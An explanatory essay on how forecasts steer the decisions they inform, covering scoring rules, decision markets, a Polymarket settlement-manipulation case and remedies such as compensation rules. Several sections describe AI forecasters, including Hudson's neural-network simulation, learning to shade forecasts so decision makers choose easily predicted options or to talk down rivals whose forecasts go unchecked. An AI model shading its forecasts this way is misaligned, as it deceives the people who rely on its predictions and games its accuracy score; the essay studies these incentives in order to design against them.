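# How forecasts can steer the decisions they inform, and what this means for predictive AI

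## How can a forecast steer a decision?

People and organisations often choose between options by asking how each is likely to turn out. The forecaster, which may be a human expert, a betting market or an AI system, has some power over the choice, because a different forecast could have led to a different choice. In the 1950s, statisticians worked out how to pay forecasters to reward honesty, but they assumed that a forecast has no effect on events. Economists and computer scientists have since studied what happens when it does. The question matters more with AI because one proposal for keeping very capable systems safe, which Hudson discusses in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025), is to let them only make predictions.

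Suppose a foundation can pay for only one of two research projects, a new kind of battery (A) or a cheap way of taking salt out of seawater (B). It wants the one more likely to succeed, so it asks a forecaster. The forecaster believes that A has a 60% chance of success and B has a 20% chance, but the foundation sees only the probabilities the forecaster reports, which may differ from those beliefs. If the forecaster reports 15% for A and 20% for B, the foundation pays for B and gives up a project that the forecaster believed was three times as likely to succeed. Shading means reporting an estimate that differs from one's belief in order to gain from the effect of the report.

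Each of the two numbers is a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome if the foundation chooses a given option. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts a different future temperature for each scenario of air pollution.

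The foundation is the decision maker, and its decision rule maps reported forecasts to the option it chooses. The foundation follows the max rule, which picks the option with the best forecast. Another common type is the threshold rule. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the town park if the reported chance of rain is below some level, and in a rented banquet hall if it is above. The threshold is the chance of rain at which the mayor would be equally happy with either place, so a forecaster who knows what the mayor wants can work out the rule.

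### Scores that reward honesty

A flat fee gives the forecaster no reason to be careful or honest. A scoring rule makes the payment depend on both the report and what then happens. Write S(r, p) for the score that a forecaster with belief p expects to get from reporting r. The rule is proper if S(p, p) is at least as large as S(r, p) for every possible p and r, so that no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the two best-known examples to papers by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. For a yes-or-no event to which the forecaster gives probability r, they come down to this:

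- Quadratic (or Brier) score: −(1 − r)² if the event happens, and −r² if it does not.
- Logarithmic score: ln r if the event happens, and ln(1 − r) if it does not.

Both scores are zero at best. A sponsor who wants to pay out positive amounts can multiply the score by any positive number and add a fixed fee, and the rule stays proper.

Suppose the foundation has already committed itself to project A, so that the report can no longer change anything. The forecaster believes in a 60% chance of success. Its expected quadratic score is −0.6(1 − r)² − 0.4r², which simplifies to −0.24 − (r − 0.6)². The second term is a penalty equal to the squared distance between report and belief, and it vanishes only when r is 0.6. The logarithmic score has its peak in the same place:

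| Report for project A | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 60% (honest) | −0.24 | −0.673 |
| 80% | −0.28 | −0.778 |
| 100% | −0.40 | minus infinity |

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. For example, a formula could pay the forecaster the probability it gave to whatever happened: r if the project succeeds and 1 − r if it fails. If the forecaster believes the project has a 60% chance of success, its expected payment is 0.4 + 0.2r. This is highest at r = 1, so the forecaster should claim to be certain of success. Gneiting and Raftery warn against this type of linear score "despite its intuitive appeal".

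The logarithmic score also matters for AI because developers train large language models to predict text by minimising its negative, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023).

The check above depended on the foundation having already decided. Most of the literature makes a similar assumption, often without stating it. Boeken and colleagues found it stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event. Once the report determines which project gets the money, the calculation has to include the report's effects, and the proof of honesty no longer holds.

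### Prices as forecasts

A decision maker can also consult a crowd through a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay if an event happens. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) explains why the price works as a probability. Suppose a contract pays $1 if project A succeeds and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance of success at 60%, and who cares only about expected profit, will buy at any price below 60 cents and sell at any price above it. Such trading pulls the price towards a consensus estimate. Monthly volume on two such exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026).

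A small market, such as one inside a company, may have too few traders for buyers and sellers to find each other. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, solves this problem. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) sets out a design that is in effect a proper scoring rule shared by successive traders. The price is the current report. Anyone may replace it by agreeing to pay the score that the old report earns and receive the score that the new one earns, so the trader's profit is the new score minus the old score.

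Suppose the program uses the logarithmic score multiplied by $100, and a trader moves the price for project A from 50 cents to 60. If the project succeeds, the trader gains 100 × ln(0.6/0.5), or about $18. If it fails, the trader loses about $22. Someone who believes the chance of success is 60% expects to make about $2, and would expect less from moving the price to any other level. Each trader receives the score of the new price minus the score of the previous one, so the scores in between cancel and only the opening and final prices affect what the sponsor owes. With an opening price of 50 cents, the sponsor can never owe more than $100 × ln 2, or about $69, however many people trade. Chen and Pennock note that honesty is certain to be the best strategy only for someone who trades once. A trader who plans to return may bluff, then profit from correcting the people it misled.

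*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each action, plus a decision rule that turns their forecasts into a choice. The foundation could open one market on whether project A would succeed if funded and another on whether B would, then fund the project whose market has the higher price. It would then cancel all trades in the other market, since nobody can find out how the rejected project would have gone.

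### Routes of influence

Shading works through the decision maker's choice. The forecaster changes the numbers but not the projects, and the foundation then chooses by applying its rule to those numbers. In Boutilier's hiring example, a committee member who prefers one candidate can misreport the odds that another will accept a competing offer, and so change the order in which the committee makes its own offers.

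A forecast can also change the outcome because people react to it. Such a forecast is called performative, and it can be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, so publishing it makes a run more or less likely. A forecast can prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a prediction of rising Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing and cases then fall. Researchers use the term "fixed point" for a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, and in some situations no such forecast exists.

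Conditional forecasts can remove this difficulty. Boeken and colleagues show that if a forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, then the probability of the outcome given that action does not depend on the forecast. The forecaster in the Covid-19 case can say how many infections to expect with distancing and how many without, and both numbers can be right. But the condition does not always hold. If the foundation publishes a high estimate for the battery project and good engineers apply to join it as a result, the estimate has raised the chance of success other than through the funding decision.

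Even where the condition holds, conditional forecasts can give a forecaster a reason to shade its answers. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to intensive-care patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be correct, because the patient gets extra care if the forecast is above 70%, which lowers the risk to 20%, and otherwise the risk stays at 90%. So the hospital asks for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Honest answers would now be correct whatever the staff decide, but a forecaster rewarded for accuracy does better by reporting the true 90% for no extra care and something even higher for extra care. The hospital then withholds the extra care, and the forecaster is scored on the 90% forecast, which is accurate and easier to score well on than the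 20% one.

In outcome manipulation, someone changes the event itself, instead of the forecast, to profit from a prediction. Suppose project B gets the money after a forecast of 20%. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster receives −0.04 if the project fails and −0.64 if it succeeds, so a forecaster who also works on the project would profit from its failure. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) raise this worry about companies that run internal markets on whether a product will launch successfully, which may reward sabotage. They study scoring rules that do not reward harmful actions, and Chen and Pennock report that these rules can cost the sponsor many times more when there are many forecasters.

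A recent case on Polymarket shows how this can happen at scale. In February 2026 the exchange launched a contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at its start. A holder could tip the result by trading Bitcoin itself in the last seconds. Dai and colleagues found that after the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the ten seconds before each settlement. Prices then partly reversed within another ten seconds, as one would expect if traders had pushed the price rather than reacted to news. In the tenth of windows with the most unusual last-moment trading, a side with a 90% to 100% chance just before the close lost 34% of the time when the burst of trading ran against it, compared with 1% in normal windows.

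They attribute $8.2 million of gains in two months to 821 accounts. They identified these accounts by their profits in the suspicious windows, so that sum is weaker evidence of intent than the overturned results are. The best evidence came in August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over 60 seconds, instead of the price at one instant. After that, late pushes against the favoured side succeeded no more often than chance movements in normal windows.

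### What the forecaster wants

A score-seeking forecaster cares only about its accuracy score, but it can still have an incentive to favour one project for funding, because some outcomes are easier to forecast than others. It can expect a better score on project B, which will very probably fail, than on project A, which is close to a coin toss. Under the max rule, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fully remove this incentive for a single forecaster, a result that Hudson credits to Othman and Sandholm.

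An outcome-interested forecaster also gains or loses depending on which option the decision maker chooses. Boutilier's weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall and may get a small kickback if the ceremony takes place there. A company's expert on future demand may work in a division that hopes for a larger research budget. Such a forecaster looks for the report that maximizes the score plus the private benefit. The forecaster gets the whole benefit once the report changes the decision, whereas a proper score falls gradually as the report moves away from the forecaster's belief.

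Which description fits an AI system depends on how its developers trained it and what it learned. Training on past data does not directly reward steering, since a prediction about something that has already happened cannot change it. Hudson lists several ways steering might still arise. For instance, a system might search through possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score, or carry over what it learned from historical data into a setting where its predictions do have effects.

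### Why a good track record does not settle the matter

Checking how earlier forecasts turned out can miss shading. Suppose the foundation faces a hundred pairs of projects like A and B, and each time the forecaster reports 15% for the better project and 20% for the worse one. The foundation funds the worse project every time. About 20 of the hundred succeed, as forecast, so the forecaster's record looks perfect. Honest reports would have led to about 60 successes. The 15% figures were badly wrong, but the foundation has no results to compare them with because it never funded the better projects.

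Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right for the options that the decision maker might actually take after seeing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the others. The forecast helps to determine which options those are, so a forecaster can shift its errors to options that won't be taken, where nobody will see them. Decision markets have the same weakness. A trader who pushes down the price of the better project gets the stake back when the foundation rejects that project and cancels the trades, which is why *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes such manipulation as costless after the fact.

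The forecaster's record offers some protection against overstating a favored project's chances, but less against understating a rival's. A forecaster who wanted project B to win could instead have reported 65% for it and an honest 60% for A. Over many such forecasts, the foundation would have seen the projects it funded fail too often to match the forecasts, and the forecaster's score would have suffered.

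Unlike the foundation, Boutilier's mayor can check every forecast against an outcome, because whether it rains does not depend on where the ceremony is held. If a forecaster keeps reporting 50% on days with a 30% chance of rain, the error will become visible over time. In many decisions about funding, hiring or medical treatment, the outcome of interest exists only for the chosen option, so forecasts about the other options cannot be checked.

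## Can a forecaster paid only for accuracy gain by misleading?

A forecaster paid only for accuracy can gain by misleading, even if it does not care which option the decision maker chooses. Othman and Sandholm first formalized the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their model, a decision maker asks one forecaster for the chance of success under each option, then picks the option with the highest forecast (the max rule). The forecaster knows this and wants only a good score, which depends only on its forecast for the option taken.

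Their example, which Hudson retells, has two options. The forecaster believes that option 1 has a 50% chance of success and option 2 a 25% chance, and the decision maker pays by the logarithmic score. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the decision maker takes option 1, and the expected score is

0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.693.

Suppose the forecaster instead reports 20% for option 1 and an honest 25% for option 2. The decision maker now takes option 2, and the expected score rises to

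0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The forecaster has improved its score and halved the decision maker's chance of success.

The false 20% doesn't lower the forecaster's score, since nobody tries option 1, and a report of 1% would have done just as well. To get option 2 chosen by overstating it, the forecaster would have to report more than 50%, and even 51% gives an expected score of −0.703, slightly worse than it would get by reporting honestly.

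Even a forecaster who doesn't want to mislead anyone has little reason to carefully estimate how an option would turn out if the decision maker will probably reject it. If the foundation asks about an extra project that looks hopeless, the forecaster earns the same for a wild guess as for a careful estimate, as long as both are low enough that the foundation turns the project down.

### Why symmetric scores cannot prevent it

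Other scoring rules have the same problem as the logarithmic score. A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats success and failure alike, so that a forecast of 30% earns after a success what a forecast of 70% earns after a failure. The logarithmic and quadratic scores are both symmetric. Othman and Sandholm proved that under the max rule, no symmetric score can make honesty at least as good as every other report and strictly better than any report that misstates the chance of success of the option taken. They call this property quasi-strict propriety. It is weaker than strict propriety, which is impossible here because no payment can strictly reward honesty about options that the decision maker is certain to reject. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, amended the definition to allow for ties and extended the analysis to other decision rules.

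The theorem holds because of the shape of G(p), the expected score of an honest forecaster on an option with chance of success p. For any fixed report, the expected score is p times the score after a success plus (1 − p) times the score after a failure, which is a straight line as p varies. Honesty gives the highest expected score at each p, so G(p) is the upper edge of all these lines, which is a bowl-shaped curve. By symmetry, G(p) equals G(1 − p), so the bottom of the bowl is at 50%.

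To the left of that point, G falls as success becomes more likely. When two options each have less than a 50% chance of success, the decision maker wants the likelier one, but the forecaster expects a better score on the other. The forecaster can get the less likely option chosen by reporting that the likelier one has an even lower chance. Only a flat G would remove the conflict, but a score with a flat G does not strictly reward accuracy.

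Boeken and colleagues have since proved a related result that does not depend on the max rule. If a forecast may affect the outcome in any way, ordinary scoring rules cannot in general guarantee correct forecasts.

An asymmetric score can escape the theorem if its G never falls as success becomes more likely. Othman and Sandholm found one that amounts to the quadratic score plus one point if the chosen option succeeds. It pays 2r − r² after a success and −r² after a failure, where r is the reported probability of success. An honest forecaster expects to earn p², where p is the chosen option's chance of success. In the example above, an honest forecaster now expects to earn 0.25, while one who steers the decision maker to option 2 expects only 0.0625.

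If the bonus is less than one point, the forecaster can still gain by shading its forecasts for some pairs of unlikely options. No fixed bonus is large enough to remove this incentive in every case under the logarithmic score, because the downward slope of its G gets ever steeper as the chance of success approaches zero.

The payment must also fit the decision maker's rule. Suppose the foundation favors project A and will fund B only if B leads by more than ten percentage points. The forecaster now believes that A has a 45% chance and B a 50% chance. With the one-point bonus, the forecaster earns 0.2025 by reporting honestly, which gets A funded, but 0.25 by reporting 39% for A, which gets B funded. Chen and Kash report that Othman and Sandholm showed that their property requires a decision rule that switches between options only where the reported chances are equal.

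When there are more than two possible outcomes, a bonus for success has to be replaced by a payment that rises with the decision maker's utility, a number for how good each outcome is. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a forecaster who recommends an option and predicts its results. They show that the payments under which honesty is always a best strategy amount to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the decision maker's project. Each share might pay $1 per unit of utility, so a forecaster who owns shares wants the project to go well.

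This solution limits what the decision maker can learn. The payment can strictly reward an honest estimate of the expected utility, but not an honest estimate of, say, the variance or the chance of one particular result. If the foundation also pays for an accurate forecast of the chance of a fire at the battery plant, the forecaster has a reason to recommend whichever project has the more predictable fire risk.

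Hudson considers the need for a utility function a serious obstacle for AI, because people find it very hard to specify how much they value everything that might happen. The obstacle is smaller if people can judge how good the outcome is after it happens, since the shares pay according to the utility actually obtained. But Hudson points out that some outcomes could change what people value, or their ability to report it honestly, which would corrupt that judgement.

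### The pull towards predictable options

A forecaster with a symmetric score prefers options that are almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, so its interests conflict with the decision maker's only in some choices. With two options and two outcomes, it gains by understating the better option's chance of success exactly when the worse option's chance is further from 50%. This happens whenever the two chances add up to less than 100%.

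| Better option | Worse option | Expected log score, better option | Expected log score, worse option | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | −0.325 | −0.500 | No |
| 70% | 40% | −0.611 | −0.673 | No |
| 60% | 20% | −0.673 | −0.500 | Yes |
| 50% | 25% | −0.693 | −0.562 | Yes |
| 5% | 1% | −0.199 | −0.056 | Yes |

A forecaster that seeks a high score has little reason to mislead a surgeon choosing between operations that succeed 90% and 80% of the time, because the better operation is also easier to forecast. The risk is greater for a research foundation or an investor in start-ups, because most candidates will fail and the most hopeless ones are the easiest to forecast. If two candidates have a 5% and a 1% chance of success, a forecaster that gets the worse one chosen cuts the decision maker's chance of success to a fifth of what it could have been.

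When many outcomes are possible, the forecaster prefers options with more predictable results. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare an excellent option that could lead to any of several equally likely outcomes with one that is certain to end badly. On a version of the quadratic score where a perfect forecast earns 1, an honest forecaster expects 0.1 from the excellent option if it has ten equally likely outcomes, and 1 from the bad one. Hudson describes an extreme form of this worry for very capable AI systems, noting that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

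Protecting the grading from interference does not solve this problem. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, discusses language models that sell advice, such as which vendor to hire, and proposes to keep each adviser's report from influencing the evidence used to grade that adviser. This barrier stops a model from getting a better grade by persuading the evaluator. But the forecaster in Othman and Sandholm's example doesn't influence the evaluator; it gains by changing which of its forecasts is graded. Della Penna treats the link between advice and decision as a separate problem that the barrier does not solve.

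### Traders gain where the price is wrong

A decision market rewards traders for correcting prices, so a trader gains most if the decision maker takes the most mispriced option, whether or not its outcome is predictable.

Chen, Kash and colleagues illustrate this in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* with a project manager who will hire one of two developers, A and B. The manager runs a market for each developer on whether they would finish the project on time if hired. The prices are 60% for A and 80% for B. A trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%.

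If a trader honestly raises A's price to 70%, the manager still hires B and cancels the trades on A, so the trader earns nothing. But if the trader also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and cancels the trades on B, and the trader keeps the profit from correcting A's price. Hiring A instead of B lowers the project's chance of finishing on time from 80% to 70%.

With the logarithmic score multiplied by $100, the expected profit from moving a price from m to one's belief p is

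100 × [p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))] dollars.

This is zero if the price is already right and grows with the size of the error. For A, it is about $2.16. The incentive to mislead the manager comes entirely from the error in A's price. The two chances in this example add up to more than 100%, so a lone forecaster with an ordinary symmetric score would have had no reason to mislead.

The trader can also have a reason to get a bad developer hired. Suppose the trader learns that A is far worse than people think and has only a 30% chance of finishing on time. Correcting A's price from 60% to 30% is worth about $18, but only if the manager hires A. The trader therefore has a strong reason to push B's price below 30% so that the manager chooses A.

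The success bonus that solved the problem for a lone forecaster doesn't work in a decision market. If the project succeeds, the scores for the new price and the old price both include the bonus, so it cancels out when the market maker subtracts one score from the other. Othman and Sandholm proved that under the max rule, no scoring rule makes honesty optimal in a decision market, even for someone who trades only once. Chen and colleagues extended this result to every decision rule that sometimes gives an option no chance. Their remedy is to choose at random, with some chance for every option.

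Misleading the manager is risky unless the trader is sure to trade last. Suppose the trader pushes B down to 69% and someone else then pushes it back up to 80%. The manager hires B, so the trades on B count, and the first trader expects to lose about $3.07 on them. The trader stands to gain $2.16 if nobody reverses the move, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the trader puts the chance of a reversal below about 41%.

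### An experiment with urns

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel tested this incentive directly in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (2017). A computer program played the decision maker, whose goal was to draw a black ball from one of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, of which 32 or 68 were black. The participants, workers on Amazon's website for small online jobs, Mechanical Turk, knew the exact numbers. Each traded alone for eight rounds in two markets, one for each urn, through an automated market maker.

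The experimenters compared four rules for drawing from the urns. In one group, the program drew a ball from both urns, so there was no decision to influence. In the others, it chose an urn by flipping a coin, by following the max rule, or at random with better odds for the higher-priced urn. The experimenters varied the starting prices so that misleading the program could pay in about half of the rounds. In their design, misleading it paid about five times as much as honesty on average. The trading screen displayed the expected payout from each market.

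| Way of choosing | Participants | Worse urn ended with the higher price | Program drew from the worse urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both urns, no decision | 67 | 17.4% | not applicable |
| Coin flip | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Random, favouring the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Max rule | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Some participants misled the program. The experimenters added up how far the two final prices were from the true chances. In rounds where misleading could pay, this total error was roughly 34 points in the group with no decision to influence and 5.7 points higher under the max rule. In the other rounds, the groups' errors did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that participants misled the program deliberately, because confusion about the max rule should have raised errors in both kinds of round. Participants who could influence the decision also earned more on average.

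The damage was small, however. The worse urn ended up with the higher price in 21.8% of cases under the max rule, compared with 17.4% when there was no decision to influence. If traders had taken every profitable chance to mislead, the program would have gone to the worse urn in about half of all rounds. Most of the wrong choices seem to have come from careless or incomplete trading, since they were common even among people who knew the true numbers and had nothing to gain from hiding them.

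The experiment tested the incentive created by a mispriced market and provides little evidence about the incentive to favour predictable options. An urn with 32 black balls is just as predictable as one with 68, so only the starting prices gave anyone a reason to prefer the worse urn.

Under random choice, prices were about as misleading as under the max rule, and the program often drew from the worse urn even when prices pointed to the better one. But the theoretical remedy from Chen and colleagues combines random choice with larger payments when the decision maker takes an unlikely option, to make traders indifferent to the choice. The experimenters describe only the ordinary market score, so their result is stronger evidence against random choice alone than against the full remedy.

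In another version, the experimenters matched participants in pairs and showed them a clock. They compared only the coin flip, with 92 participants, and the max rule, with 94. In rounds where misleading could pay, the max rule no longer increased the pricing error, which was 0.6 points smaller than with the coin flip. This result is too imprecise to support the experimenters' conclusion that a second trader eliminates manipulation. The estimate has a standard error of about 5 points and rests on 283 pairs of markets, compared with 1,548 in the one-trader experiment. The data are still consistent with an increase of 5.7 points, as large as the earlier effect.

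In a later laboratory study, however, how well prices combined traders' information depended on whether the decision rule gave traders a reason to be honest. The study, ElKashef's (2023) *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, gave participants different pieces of information, and prices did combine them. ElKashef knew of only two earlier experimental studies of decision markets, so the evidence on human traders remains thin.

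### From casual traders to trained systems

Participants in the one-trader experiment earned an average of $2.49 for about 15 minutes, or roughly 30 cents a round. Few people would work hard at a trading strategy for that. But the experimenters made manipulation unusually easy. They admitted only people with a perfect score on a test of the rules, which excluded nearly half the applicants, and the software did the arithmetic for them. If people seldom mislead under these conditions, employees who trade occasionally in a company's market may well mislead even less often.

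Habit also seems to have played a part. The experimenters knew exactly how to manipulate the market, but they report feeling tempted not to in their own trial runs, because most traders are so used to pushing a price towards what they believe. Practice and larger rewards could weaken this habit. The experimenters mention the American Civics Exchange, which awarded cash prizes based on prices at a monthly deadline. Within the first month, traders were distorting prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond, and the exchange switched to a random closing time.

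A highly optimised AI forecaster may have no such habit, and it can act on the incentive without understanding it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. Hudson demonstrated this in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Neural networks forecast the outcomes of each action, and a simulated decision maker with randomly generated preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best. Training adjusted the networks in any direction that improved their score, even when the improvement came from altering the decision.

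The networks learned to steer the decision maker towards actions that were easy to predict. Their forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate than those of networks trained with a zero-sum score, which removes the gain from steering. The steering networks' accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and at that point the decision maker's results stopped improving. The errors also reinforced themselves, because a network with a bad forecast for an action scored better if the decision maker avoided that action. Training therefore discouraged corrections that would have made the action more attractive.

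Hudson's simulation shows that optimisation can produce a forecaster that exploits an incentive most of the human traders left unused. It does not show that a system trained only on past data would learn to steer decisions, because Hudson deliberately built the forecasts' effect on the decision into the training. Developers could create similar conditions by accident if they kept training a forecaster on its scores from decisions that its own forecasts had influenced.

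## How far can a forecaster that wants a particular decision push it?

A score-seeking forecaster steers towards whichever option earns it a better score. An outcome-interested forecaster prefers one option from the start, and will bias its forecast whenever getting that option is worth more to it than the accuracy it gives up. If the forecast can be checked whatever the decision maker does, the forecaster can change only close decisions. But when only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked, even a tiny interest in the outcome can overturn a decision that was not close.

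### What shading costs

In the example from Boutilier, a mayor holds a ceremony in the town park if the forecast chance of rain is low enough, and otherwise rents a banquet hall whose owner is related to the forecaster. Suppose the mayor values a dry ceremony in the park at 100, a wet one at 0, and a ceremony in the hall at 60 in any weather. If the chance of rain is p, the park is worth 100 × (1 − p) on average. That equals 60 when p is 40%, so the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is above 40%.

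Under the quadratic score used so far, misreporting by d lowers the expected score by d². The mayor pays the forecaster according to a version that adds the squared errors on both outcomes, rain and no rain, so misreporting by d lowers the expected score by 2d².

Let B be the value of the hall booking to the forecaster, in the same units as the score. The forecaster gets all of B as soon as its report passes 40%, so it has no reason to go further. If its belief is x below the threshold, raising its report to the threshold worsens its expected score by 2x². It therefore gains by overstating the chance of rain when x is less than √(B/2). If B = 0.02, this limit is 0.10, so the forecaster overstates the chance of rain whenever it believes that chance is between 30% and 40%.

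| Forecaster's belief | Cost of reporting just over 40% | Does shading pay if B = 0.02? | Mayor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.0008 | Yes | 2 |
| 35% | 0.0050 | Yes | 5 |
| 31% | 0.0162 | Yes | 9 |
| 28% | 0.0288 | No | 0 |

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores −2, so a benefit of 0.02 is a hundredth of the range. It can still move a forecast by ten percentage points, because small misreports lower a quadratic score very little. To halve that shift, the mayor would have to multiply the score by four.

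The mayor never loses more than 10, because the forecaster can change the decision only when the two places are worth nearly the same. If every chance of rain were equally likely, the forecaster would mislead the mayor on one ceremony in ten, at an average loss of 5 each time. But people often ask for a forecast because a decision is close, and the forecaster can change a larger share of those decisions.

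The mayor could also keep the threshold secret. Boutilier notes that this weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because a forecaster that can guess the threshold well enough will still distort its forecasts near it.

### Talking a rival down is free

Whether it rains doesn't depend on where the mayor holds the ceremony, so the forecast can be scored whatever the mayor decides, and any misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score. Boutilier deliberately leaves out the harder case, in which the decision maker sees a result only for the option it chooses.

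Suppose the foundation is choosing between the battery project and the desalination project, which the forecaster now believes have a 60% and a 40% chance of success, respectively. The two are equally hard to forecast, so a symmetric accuracy score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either. But the forecaster gains 0.02 if the foundation funds desalination.

The forecaster could overstate desalination's chances by reporting just over 60%. The foundation then funds the project and finds out whether it succeeds. Because this forecast is scored, the forecaster loses 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 for misreporting by 20 points, four times what it gains. It could instead understate the battery project's chances, reporting 39% for it and an honest 40% for desalination. The foundation still funds desalination but scores the forecaster only on the honest number, so the forecaster loses nothing by misreporting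 and keeps the whole 0.02.

If the battery project had a 95% chance of success and desalination 5%, which are again equally hard to forecast, overstating desalination's chance enough to get it chosen would worsen the forecaster's expected score by about 1.62. Understating the battery project's chance as 4% would still not affect the score. A benefit of 0.02, or even a thousandth of that, would therefore be enough incentive to replace a near-certain success with a near-certain failure, unless someone else corrected the forecast.

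The same asymmetry makes it easier for a forecaster to stop a project than to get one approved. Suppose the foundation will fund a single project if the forecast is above 50%. If the forecaster gets a weak project funded by overstating its chances, the forecast will be tested against the result. If it blocks a strong project by understating its chances, the forecast is never tested, so the forecaster loses whatever reward it expected from being scored but isn't penalized for the error.

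A learning program can find this kind of strategy by itself. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated a single program learning to forecast in a decision market that always chose the option with the better forecast. Depending on its starting settings, the program learned different manipulative strategies, one of which relied on sharply lowering its forecast for the other option. The program learned from its market score and had no outside interest in the choice, so the experiment shows that the tactic is easy to learn but doesn't show how a program with a preferred option would use it.

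Under Othman and Sandholm's success bonus, an honest forecaster expects to earn the square of the chosen project's chance of success, so a forecaster who understates a better project's chances to get a worse one chosen expects to earn less. Steering the foundation from a 60% project to a 40% one lowers the forecaster's expected earnings by 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, far more than 0.02. Steering it from a 5% project to a 1% one lowers them by only 0.0024, so the bonus offers little protection when every project is unlikely to succeed.

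### Deducting the forecaster's private benefit

For decisions like the mayor's, Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, which is a payment that takes into account what the forecaster gains from the decision itself. The forecaster cares about the payment and the private benefit together, so it is their sum that has to be a proper score. His theorem says that a rule makes honesty optimal if and only if it has this form:

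payment = a proper score − the forecaster's benefit from the decision taken.

If the score is strictly proper, only an honest report maximizes the forecaster's expected score. The mayor could therefore pay the quadratic score and deduct 0.02 whenever the ceremony goes to the hall, so that the forecaster would gain nothing by getting the hall chosen. The mayor doesn't have to reveal the threshold, and can just promise to deduct whatever benefit the forecaster gets from the decision.

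The deduction can discourage the forecaster from taking part. If the forecaster expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway, it does better to say nothing and keep the whole kickback. To prevent this, the mayor has to guarantee the forecaster at least as much as it would get from its favourite decision. In the worst case, that costs as much as the largest difference between the forecaster's benefits from any two decisions. Boutilier advises consulting experts who share the decision maker's interests, have little stake in the decision, or can be required to give a forecast, as employees can.

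The decision maker also has to know what the forecaster would gain from each decision under each outcome, though only the differences between decisions matter. For example, the mayor can ignore money that the forecaster receives wherever the ceremony takes place, because it has no effect on the forecaster's report.

Suppose the mayor knows each benefit only to within a range of width δ. Boutilier shows that the forecaster can then gain at most 2δ by misreporting. In the worst case, the deduction is δ too low for the decision the forecaster wants and δ too high for the other one. If the mayor always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint, the two errors add up to at most δ, so the limit falls to δ.

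By the same calculation as before, a gain of δ can motivate a misreport of at most √(δ/2). Suppose the mayor knows that the kickback is worth between 0.015 and 0.02, and that the forecaster gains nothing from the park. Then δ is 0.005, and the forecaster will misreport by at most 5 percentage points instead of 10. The mayor's largest possible loss also falls from 10 to 5. The remaining error can favor either option. If the mayor deducts 0.02 but the kickback is worth only 0.015, the forecaster will slightly prefer the park.

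How much harm a misreport can do depends on how quickly the options diverge in value on either side of the threshold. In this example, the mayor loses 1 for every percentage point. If a wet ceremony were a disaster, the same shading could do far more harm. Boutilier therefore suggests a score with steep penalties near thresholds where a wrong choice is very harmful. The penalties can be gentler elsewhere, because a misreport that leaves the decision unchanged does no harm.

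These limits do not apply to the foundation. If the foundation deducts exactly the right amount, the forecaster is left with only its accuracy score, which can itself reward shading the forecast, as Othman and Sandholm showed. If the deduction is slightly wrong, the forecaster keeps a slight preference for one project. When the two projects are equally hard to forecast, that preference is enough to make it talk down the other project, because doing so does not lower its score.

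The deduction is harder to work out for an AI forecaster. A mayor can learn of a family tie and estimate what a kickback is worth, but nobody can look up how much accuracy a trained system would give up to get a particular decision, or whether it prefers one at all. If its developers can't tell which option it favours, their best estimate of the benefit to it may be zero, which makes the compensation rule an ordinary score. The deduction must also affect the system's behaviour. Points taken off a score can shape a system during training but may have no effect on it afterwards.

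Boutilier mentions that a decision maker could infer limits on an expert's interests from the expert's past behavior. This works for an AI system only if it behaves the same in tests as when its forecasts affect decisions.

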